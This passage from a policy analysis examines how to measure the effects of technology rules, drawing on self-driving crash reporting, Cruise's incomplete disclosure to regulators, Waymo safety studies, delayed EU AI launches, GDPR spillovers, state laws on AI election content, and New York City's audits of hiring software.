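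Companies also chose where to test, and a car is less likely to disengage on a quiet suburban street than in central San Francisco. A company could also do its hardest testing in another state, where California did not count it. The disengagement figure could even reward bad practice, because a cautious driver who takes over early makes the company look worse than one who waits to see what happens.

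The requirement applied only to cars under a testing permit, not to commercial service under a deployment permit. The 2026 rules abolished it. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, companies must instead report miles driven, system failures, hard braking during tests, and cars that stop in traffic and need a person to move them. The braking rule applies on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, when a car slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. These thresholds leave a company less room for reinterpretation than a judgement about safety does, though hard braking is sometimes the right response.

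The reports on stranded cars also give the DMV information about incidents it had previously learned of only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and a study of crashes would miss nearly all of these stops. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

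### The federal crash-reporting order

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, ordered companies to report automated-vehicle crashes in every state. The order covers cars that can do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise, though the reporting duty for these is narrower. A company has to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

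NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the crash-reporting rules from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, this also applies if a vehicle is towed away. The deadline for the most serious crashes was previously one day. Companies report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or the crash meets another condition, such as involving no other vehicle. Failing to report truthfully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

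NHTSA defended the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a request to extend the reporting for three more years. It said that its staff had often taken several days to follow up on reports, and that companies tended to call about notable crashes immediately. It estimated that the changes would cut the total work of reporting from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

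Researchers can't directly compare crash totals from before and after the new damage threshold. Waymo calculates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. If companies stop reporting some of these collisions, the total will fall even if the cars are no safer.

The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that one company may report more crashes than another because it has more cars covering more miles. State totals are hard to compare for the same reason. By mid-2026 companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but California also had far more self-driving traffic. California's new mileage reports should help, though they cover only one of the three states.

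Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* identified two further weaknesses. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential, and they need to report a crash only once they have notice of it. Ford learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving its driver-assistance system two weeks later, from a social media post. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets more closely, so comparing reported crashes could make them look worse than a carmaker that collects less data.

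### Cruise and the missing part of the crash

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run commercial robotaxis in San Francisco around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles didn't want to take all the cars off the road, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

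On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not told officials about it.

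The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every other city, so California's decision also took cars off the road in Arizona and Texas. The company's early reports under the federal order had also left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over those reports and separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that year.

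Penalties like these work only if someone discovers the omission. Without the full video, the federal data would have described a car that hit a pedestrian and stopped. The crash count would have been correct, but officials would not have known about the most dangerous thing the car did. Regulators who rely on developers to report AI incidents could have the same problem.

The same problem affects the data as a whole, in a milder form. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used an AI model to classify crashes from the companies' written descriptions, then compared its answers with other fields on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the damaged areas showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle. The model recognised only 7 of these, although Jang had told it to ignore fault and consider only the contact. The forms named a police agency in 512 crashes. In 237 of those, the description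 did not mention the police, and the model judged the crash too minor to report to them.

### Driverless and human crash rates

The most recent independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. They took data on Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and data on human drivers' crashes from state police records. Only Waymo published enough mileage data, so they could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

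Human drivers do not report about half of their crashes, while Waymo had to report even scrapes. To make the crash rates comparable, three researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

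Chance alone cannot explain that gap. A count of 64 is consistent with a long-run average of roughly 49 to 82, which puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%. The researchers' judgement is a bigger source of doubt, because they worked from the same kind of company-written descriptions that Jang found incomplete. But Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match human drivers, so even if the researchers had missed half of its reportable crashes, its rate would still have been 37% lower.

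Waymo's own research is consistent with this. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, found the largest improvement at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, against 58 expected from human drivers. Allowing for chance in the count of 3, the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

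Insurance claims provide a partial check on companies' crash reports, since other people can file claims regardless of what a company reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was 90% when compared with drivers of newer cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer vehicles. The check is only partial because Waymo supplied the mileage data.

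Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the roads they use. They provide no crash rate for Cruise, or for any company that keeps its mileage private. Jang included other companies by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rate. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a smaller share of crashes for self-driving cars than for human drivers. But a company's cars could have an unusually safe mix of crashes and still crash too often.

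### Why these figures do not show which state's rules work

A reader who compared Waymo's record in Phoenix with its record in California would draw different conclusions about state rules depending on which column of this table they used.

| City | All police-reportable crashes, compared with humans (IIHS) | Injury crashes per million miles (Waymo) | Human injury crashes per million miles (Waymo's estimate) | Injury crashes, compared with humans (Waymo) |
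|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is bigger in Phoenix in the IIHS results but bigger in San Francisco in Waymo's injury results, so the two sets of results don't clearly favour either Arizona's lighter rules or California's permits. Waymo's own injury rate is similar in the two cities, and most of the difference in the last column comes from the human drivers' injury rates.

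The studies also measured human crashes differently. Waymo adjusts its estimate for unreported injuries and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used police records from the wider urban area. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the small gap in San Francisco. The Austin result in the IIHS column means very little because it rests on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate for the four cities, human drivers would be expected to have two crashes over that distance.

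Even perfect figures for each city would describe only one company, Waymo, and it can use what it learns under California's rules to improve its cars in Phoenix, which would make the states' rules harder to compare. The states also differ in weather, street layout and which companies chose to operate there.

None of these crash studies isolates the effect of a state's self-driving rules on safety, or was designed to. The new Texas authorisation offers a better opportunity, because researchers could compare crash rates before and after May 2026 with those in Arizona, where the main rules have stayed the same since 2021. But injury crashes are now rare, and even a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 350 of them before the change to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in their rate. At Waymo's rate in Austin, that would take nearly 700 million miles before the change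 and about as many after it. Waymo had driven 21 million driverless miles there by June 2026.

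## How companies' reactions spread or blur a rule's effects

When California told Uber to get a permit for its self-driving cars, the company sent them to Arizona. A company that dislikes a local rule can also keep its product out of that place, or follow the rule everywhere because two versions would cost more than one. These reactions change what happens in places without the rule and which products people can use in places with it. A study that compares the two kinds of place can get the size of the rule's effect badly wrong.

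### Moving away from a rule

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how a business operates to fall under a lighter rule. Moving to another state is the most visible form. A developer could also stay where it is and train a model with slightly less computing power than a law's threshold.

Moving lets a company avoid a rule only if the rule applies to something the company can move. Uber could move its cars, but a firm that moved from Paris to Boston and kept its French customers would still have to obey the EU's privacy law, the GDPR.

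There is little evidence that AI developers have relocated because of AI laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it stayed. Joshua Levine reported in a 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Colorado's governor and dozens of the state's small businesses and start-ups feared the first Colorado AI law would deter the industry. He did not name a company that had left. Companies have a reason to threaten to leave whether or not they would go, so their threats are weak evidence of a rule's effect.

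Even if a company did move, it would be hard to attribute the move to a rule, because states compete for AI companies in other ways. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), a survey of state AI laws for the Institute for Family Studies, found that fourteen states had passed laws since 2023 to promote AI-related business. Indiana offers a tax credit to companies that invest at least $50 million in advanced computing and similar projects, and West Virginia exempts data centres from local zoning. If a developer left Colorado for Indiana, a researcher would have to work out how much the tax credit influenced the move.

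### Keeping a product out of the regulated market

Delayed and missing products are much better documented than relocations. AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024) covered one early delay. Euronews (2025) and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* described delays by Google and Apple.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason the company gave |
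|---|---|---|
| Meta's models that handle images as well as text | Meta announced in July 2024 that it would hold them back | "Unpredictable" regulation |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Reached iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act |
| Google's AI Overviews, summaries in search results | Arrived nine months after the US, at first in 8 of 27 member states | Regulatory burden |
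| Apple's Siri AI, a new version of its assistant | Still missing from iPhones and iPads in November 2026 | The Digital Markets Act |

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the most systematic count of these delays. It covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. People in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, although European developers could build on the model from the first day.

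GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. But GovAI had to judge the causes from public sources, and a company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it publicly.

The pattern of delays is better evidence than the explanations. Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection, yet the UK had fewer delays than the EU under broadly the same data protection law. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blamed how European authorities apply the law, and noted that the UK had quickly decided that Meta could train its AI on users' data. GovAI also blamed stricter enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. Language may explain part of the gap, because an English-language product is ready for the UK before it is ready for Poland. A researcher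 who recorded only the text of the law would treat the EU and the UK as having the same rule and miss the difference in enforcement.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. This contradicts the Cato Institute paper's June 2025 claim that the act was already dissuading leading developers from launching products in Europe. The question remains open because officials could not enforce the act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, after GovAI's data ended. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggested that American national security controls might now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation.

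#### The dispute over Siri AI

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that stops the largest technology platforms from shutting out rivals. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the act for its decision to leave Siri AI off European iPhones and iPads. Apple argued that officials wanted it to give competing assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that they had rejected its plan to open up gradually over 18 months.

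The European Commission, which enforces the act, disagreed. Its spokesman described the plan as a request for an 18-month exemption and said that nothing in the act prevents Apple from introducing new products, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). German technology site mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) offered a third explanation, that Apple had probably not finished the assistant, whose test version still lacked many languages. By November the talks had become friendlier, but Europeans still did not have the assistant. AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) reported that Apple had also decided not to release its HomeView device in the EU.

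Apple planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs and Vision Pro headsets, whose operating systems the DMA's platform duties do not cover. This favours Apple's account, because an unfinished assistant would not have been ready for the Mac either. The act probably did influence the decision, but that doesn't show whether Apple was unable to comply safely or preferred a delay to opening the iPhone to its rivals.

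Consumer groups do not accept that Europeans lose much from such delays. Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Euronews that if a company can't guarantee that its AI product is lawful, the product isn't yet safe enough to sell. This argument is good when the dispute is about a product's risks to its users, but weaker for Siri AI, where the dispute is about what competitors may do on an iPhone.

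### Following the strictest rule everywhere

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect", in which strict standards in a large, rich market spread to other places. The name comes from California's car exhaust limits, which American law allowed to be tougher than the rest of the country's and later let other states adopt. Carmakers had to build cleaner cars to keep selling in California. A company that has paid to meet a strict standard has a reason to support it elsewhere, because its local rivals will then have to pay too. For example, German carmakers that already met American limits backed stricter ones in Europe.

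Vogel was mainly explaining why other governments tighten their laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that companies can spread a rule even when no other government acts. Bradford set out five conditions for this:

1. The market is too big for companies to abandon.
2. Its officials have the expertise and the power to enforce the rule.
3. Its government wants stricter rules than other governments do.
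4. The rule applies to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Investors' money, by contrast, can leave.
5. Companies find it impossible or too expensive to make a separate version for that market.

How well the fifth condition holds varies widely between AI rules. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a second one for Illinois, but an employer can explain an automated decision to rejected applicants in Colorado and send nothing to those in Texas. Companies can also vary access to a product by country, as Apple did with Siri AI.

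#### Websites outside the reach of European law

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tested whether the GDPR changed websites that it did not cover. They followed 110,706 websites from a year before the law took effect in May 2018 until six months after. When a web page loads, it often contacts other companies' servers, which supply advertisements, videos or visitor statistics and can collect data about the visitor. The researchers counted how many of these third parties each site contacted and how many of them set a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise the same device later.

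| Location of website | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Third parties contacted | Third parties that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The percentages show the change immediately after the law took effect. The websites in the last row, 62% of the sample, had no legal duty to change anything, but they contacted 2.2% fewer third parties (90% confidence interval 2.0% to 2.4%).

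If a researcher used those websites as the comparison group for European ones, the estimated effect of the GDPR would be −7.6 − (−2.2) = −5.4 percentage points. If the GDPR caused the whole change in the comparison group, this estimate would leave out more than a quarter of the law's effect on European sites. If something else made websites worldwide cut back at the same time, the estimate would be correct.

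Peukert and colleagues looked for such an event. The most likely candidate was the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, which broke in March 2018. But websites reduced their contact with Facebook's servers much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal. The researchers still thought they could not make strong causal claims without a valid control group. The last row may also include some sites whose owners changed them as a precaution because they weren't sure whether the law applied.

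The spillover did not last. By November 2018, the sites in the last row were contacting more third parties than they had just before the law took effect. Their use of cookies had returned to its earlier level by October, while the sites that had to obey the GDPR kept theirs lower. A comparison's bias would therefore depend on when the researcher took the "after" measurement. A study of the first month would underestimate the law's effect on cookies more than a study of the fifth.

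### How the reactions distort an estimate

Suppose a state adopts a rule that reduces harm there by 10 cases a year, and a researcher uses difference-in-differences to compare that state with a neighbouring state of the same size. Nothing else changes in either state.

| Companies' reaction | Change in adopting state | Change in neighbour | Study's estimate | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
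| They obey the rule only where it applies | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| They make half the change next door as well | −10 | −5 | −5 | −15 |
| They move some harmful activity next door | −10 | +5 | −15 | −5 |
| They withhold the product where the rule applies | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The rule does the most good in the second row and the least in the third, but the study makes it look weakest in the second and strongest in the third. A legislator who relied on such estimates to choose between two rules could easily pick the worse one. If both kinds of spillover happened at once, they could cancel out and leave an estimate of −10 that was correct only by luck.

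Comparing more states shrinks the error from displaced cases, but not the error from companies changing their practices elsewhere. If the 5 displaced cases spread evenly over 49 other states, each gains about 0.1, so the study finds −10.1, which is almost exactly right for the adopting state. But half of the apparent benefit is still harm that moved to other states. If companies instead made half the change in all 49 other states, the study would find −5, while total harm would fall by 10 + 49 × 5 = 255.

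The estimate in the fourth row is correct, but the company reduced harm by withdrawing the product, without making it safer. If another state copied the rule and the company stayed in that market, harm there might not fall. The estimate also leaves out whatever people lost by not having the product. A late launch can also mislead. If Americans discover a product's faults in its first five months, Europeans receive a corrected version, and a European rule may get credit for repairs that American complaints prompted.

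A researcher can reduce these problems by recording what companies did in each place, as Peukert and colleagues did when they sorted websites by location and audience. For AI, this would mean recording which version of a model each state received and when. A researcher could also use companies that sell nothing in the adopting state as a comparison group, since the rule is less likely to have changed their behaviour. Such companies are easy to find among local employers but very hard to find among frontier developers, who are subject to several states' laws at once.

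### Whether differing state laws cost more than they teach

The Cato Institute paper questions whether state experiments with AI law are worthwhile. Its main objection is opportunity cost, meaning the projects and products that never appear because a company spent its money and staff time on compliance. It argues that state experiments can "bubble over" state borders, and that companies will design products for the biggest states, leaving smaller ones with rules they did not choose. It calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. It also questions whether state governments have enough technical staff to enforce such laws well.

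These are reasonable concerns, but the paper does not measure what it costs a company to comply with differing state laws. Its figures compare the United States with Europe. For example, American start-ups attracted 165% more venture capital than European ones in 2023. Many things besides regulation could explain that gap. Even if regulation explained all of it, the gap would reflect how strict European rules are, not the cost of having several different rules instead of one.

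A survey in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* comes closer to measuring a burden. One-third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, and 60% said they had not. The answers are self-reported, and the survey doesn't estimate what the lost features were worth. A removed feature might have been valuable or might have been what the rule was meant to stop.

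A better study would separate the work needed to comply with regulation from the extra work caused by differences between laws. Suppose three states each have a law that takes 100 hours of work to obey, and 80 of those hours go to tasks that all three laws require. A company that operates in all three states needs 80 + 3 × 20 = 140 hours. One national law would take 100, so the differences between the laws add 40 hours. An opponent might overstate this as 300 hours by adding the three laws together, and using the total in the company's accounts would overstate it as 140.

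Hayden's survey of 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 suggests that the overlap is large. It found that only 33 of them, in 12 states, specifically regulated companies that develop or use AI. Many of the others funded research, set rules for government agencies or banned sexual deepfakes. Hayden saw a growing consensus in these laws about transparency, safety and human control. In early 2026 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills, but most bills never become law.

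But the number of laws is a poor measure of how much work they create for companies. One broad law on hiring and lending software could require more work than thirty narrow ones. States that share a concern can also write incompatible rules about it. Hayden acknowledged that the laws do not all use the same definitions, and CSIS found that states disagree on key definitions and scope even where they broadly agree about frontier AI. A shared goal of safety does little to reduce the work for a company that has to classify its software under two definitions of "high risk."

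Both sides also tend to overlook that the costs of differing state rules are tied to how much researchers can learn from them. If companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, they avoid most of the cost of maintaining different versions, but researchers have little difference in behaviour to compare. The same duty therefore can't produce both the full Sacramento Effect and the full expense of fifty different versions. Companies that adapt to each state pay more, but they give researchers more to learn from.

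For frontier models, differing laws therefore probably add little cost, and regulators could probably learn little about harm by comparing them. By contrast, an employer that explains automated rejections only to applicants in Colorado has to run two procedures, and pays for the second even if no one compares the results.

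## What studies of AI laws already in force have found

Few AI laws have been in force long enough to study. The main exceptions are American state laws on AI-generated election content and a New York City law on hiring software. In both cases, researchers have struggled to observe what the laws were meant to change.

### AI-generated content in election campaigns

Twenty-six American states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 on AI-generated content in elections. Texas and Minnesota ban some content, and the other 24 states require a label. Most of the laws cover only deceptive content, such as a fake recording of an opponent, and most apply only in the last one to four months before an election. In Texas, violators can face up to a year in prison.

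*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined whether campaigns in these states use less AI. The researchers listed 12,977 candidates who ran for Congress, state office or mayor from 2023 to 2025, and collected whatever they could find of the candidates' websites, emails and posts on X. They checked the text with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and the images with one of OpenAI's models. These tools flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. The researchers then scored each campaign from 0 (no detectable AI) to 1 (all AI). The average score in most kinds of race in 2024 was about 0.06.

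The study's main comparison used a two-way fixed effects model to test whether scores changed differently in states where a law took effect than in other states over the same period.

| Candidates | Number | Estimated difference under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |
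| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues described the result for all candidates as showing no overall association. But the average score was only about 0.06, and the interval runs from almost no AI use under the laws to over a third more than usual. The result is therefore inconclusive, like most of RAND's findings on gun laws.

#### Why a simpler model gave the opposite answer

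The researchers also ran a simpler model, which linked the laws to slightly more AI use. Scores were 0.003 higher in states that required labels and 0.009 higher in states with prohibitions, after adjusting for party, funding, type of race and whether the candidate already held the office.

The two models can disagree because the simpler one also reflects lasting differences between states. Suppose campaigns in one state score 0.09 for AI use before a law and 0.08 after it, while campaigns in a state without a law go from 0.05 to 0.06. Comparing the two states after the law shows 0.02 more AI use where the law applies. Comparing the changes gives (0.08 − 0.09) − (0.06 − 0.05) = −0.02, a fall of 0.02 relative to the state without a law. Legislators may be more likely to act where campaigns already use a lot of AI, which would make the laws appear to increase AI use in the simpler model.

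The simpler model allowed each state its own starting level, but in a way that only partly removes such differences. The figure for prohibitions is especially weak because it compares just two states, Texas and Minnesota, with the rest of the country, and campaigns there could use more AI for many other reasons. The fixed effects model could not estimate the effect of prohibitions because neither state's status changed during the study.

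#### The result for federal candidates

In the table, only the estimate for federal candidates is one that chance would not easily explain. It is also large, at more than half the average score of U.S. House candidates in 2024. Gueorguieva and colleagues recalculated it in nine ways, and the results they reported were all in the same direction.

These checks offer limited reassurance because nearly all of them reuse the same few before-and-after cases. Of the 956 federal candidates in the full data set, 938 ran in 2024, and the other 18 ran in House special elections in 2023 and 2025. To compare a state before and after its law, researchers need candidates from both periods. Among the states that held those special elections, Utah appears to be the only one whose law took effect between its special election and the 2024 election. The federal estimate may therefore depend heavily on two candidates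 in one Utah special election. When so few states provide a before-and-after comparison, an ordinary confidence interval can be far too narrow.

One of the checks supports this suspicion. The researchers recorded which candidates were under a law in two ways, and these agreed for all but 0.2% of candidates. Yet switching from one to the other changed the federal estimate from −0.035 to −0.063. An estimate based on hundreds of candidates in many states should not change that much.

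The difference between federal and state candidates is also uncertain. The estimate for state candidates was −0.026, and its interval includes the federal estimate, so the laws could be having the same effect on both groups.

Gueorguieva and colleagues cautioned that their results "are not evidence that the laws caused candidates to change their behavior". They had to leave out roughly 45% of candidates for lack of usable content. They also collected much of the material after the elections, when some campaigns had taken down their websites. They used an older fixed effects method that can give misleading results when laws start in different years, and only 14 states changed status during the study.

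#### What the score leaves out

Even a precise estimate of total AI use would be weak evidence of whether the laws work, because most of them don't restrict ordinary, non-deceptive uses, such as asking a chatbot to tidy up a page about school funding. Suppose AI produced 60 of a campaign's 1,000 published items, and 3 of those 60 are deceptive fakes. A law that eliminated every fake and changed nothing else would lower the campaign's score from 0.060 to 0.057. The confidence interval for all candidates is more than 25 times as wide as that change, so the study could not have detected the law's effect.

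The study could also have missed many fakes, because it covered candidates' own websites, emails and X accounts and left out video. A candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed his defeat on a deepfake advertisement that ran against him. A video like that from an outside group would not have appeared in the data.

Another problem is that the image detector may have flagged genuine images. The researchers tested it on 340 images from an earlier study, which had labeled half of them AI-generated and half not. The detector disagreed with those labels on about 22% of the images, and it flagged roughly 10% of those labeled as not AI-generated. At that error rate, it would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if no campaign had used AI, which is more than the 6.1% it did flag. It presumably made fewer mistakes on ordinary campaign photographs, but many of the flagged images could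 still be genuine.

#### Almost no labels

Campaigns hardly ever disclosed that they had used AI. The researchers searched the text of candidates' websites and found only one statement that a site contained AI-generated content. None of the 505 X posts they checked with images that the detector had flagged carried a disclosure from the candidate or the platform.

Gueorguieva and colleagues treated missing labels as an early sign of possible non-compliance, and did not try to judge whether particular posts broke the law. A missing label is lawful if the image isn't deceptive, if the state has no labeling law, or if the election is too far away for the law to apply. Some of the flagged images may not have been AI-generated.

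In an experiment by Matthew Dempsey (2026), voters who saw an AI disclosure on campaign material rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. Labels may therefore discourage campaigns from using AI, or may just encourage them to leave the label off.

Spending reports didn't establish which candidates had used AI in their campaign material. The researchers found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, but the detectors found no AI in the material of about half of them. Most of the tools were for phoning voters, sending messages or taking notes, and only four candidates had paid for tools that produce images or graphics. Spending reports also miss the use of free chatbots.

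Meta may have better data. It requires election advertisers to disclose AI-altered content and keeps the advertisements in a public archive. Because this rule applies regardless of state law, researchers could use the archive to compare states with and without laws on such content, although the data would depend on advertisers disclosing honestly.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use the tools.

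The auditor calculates what share of each racial group and sex the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool after publishing a ratio of 0.5, though other discrimination laws still apply.

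#### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents as job applicants would. About five months after the law took effect, the students had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

These numbers may overstate how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion that someone reached in another way. Suppose two employers buy the same program. One gives the program's score 40% of the weight and the interview and work experience 30% each, so the law applies. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it is exempt unless it uses the score to overrule people's conclusions. An applicant can't see the weights, so they can't tell which employer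 had to publish an audit.

An employer with no published audit might also not use such software, or might have audited it and hidden a bad result. Employers can send the notice to applicants directly, so its absence from a website is even weaker evidence of a violation. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

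A compliance rate is impossible to calculate because it is unclear how many of the 391 employers the law applied to. The 18 audit reports would mean 90% compliance if the law applied to 20 employers, but 9% if it applied to 200.

A later count by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) suggests that published audits remained rare. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

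#### Audits that look good

Nearly all the audits in the 2024 study reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the software is mostly fair, or that employers with lower ratios chose not to publish them. A company that published a ratio of 0.6 would be giving evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it for discrimination. If it hid the audit, the city could fine it up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more. Its lawyers might also be able to argue that the law doesn't apply.

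A good ratio can also hide discrimination. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reported on a Stanford study that found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. To see how, suppose 100 black and 100 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for office jobs.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Ratio of black to white selection rates |
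|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.5 |
| Office jobs | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

An audit that combined the two jobs would find no difference, although the tool selected white applicants for office jobs twice as often.

Researchers can't tell from this evidence whether the law reduced discrimination. The audits contain no data on other cities and cover only employers that chose to publish them.

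#### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and received no new resources when the law passed.

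In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They had phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence of how many employers obey the law.

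The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, wrote that these involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how companies had posted the results.

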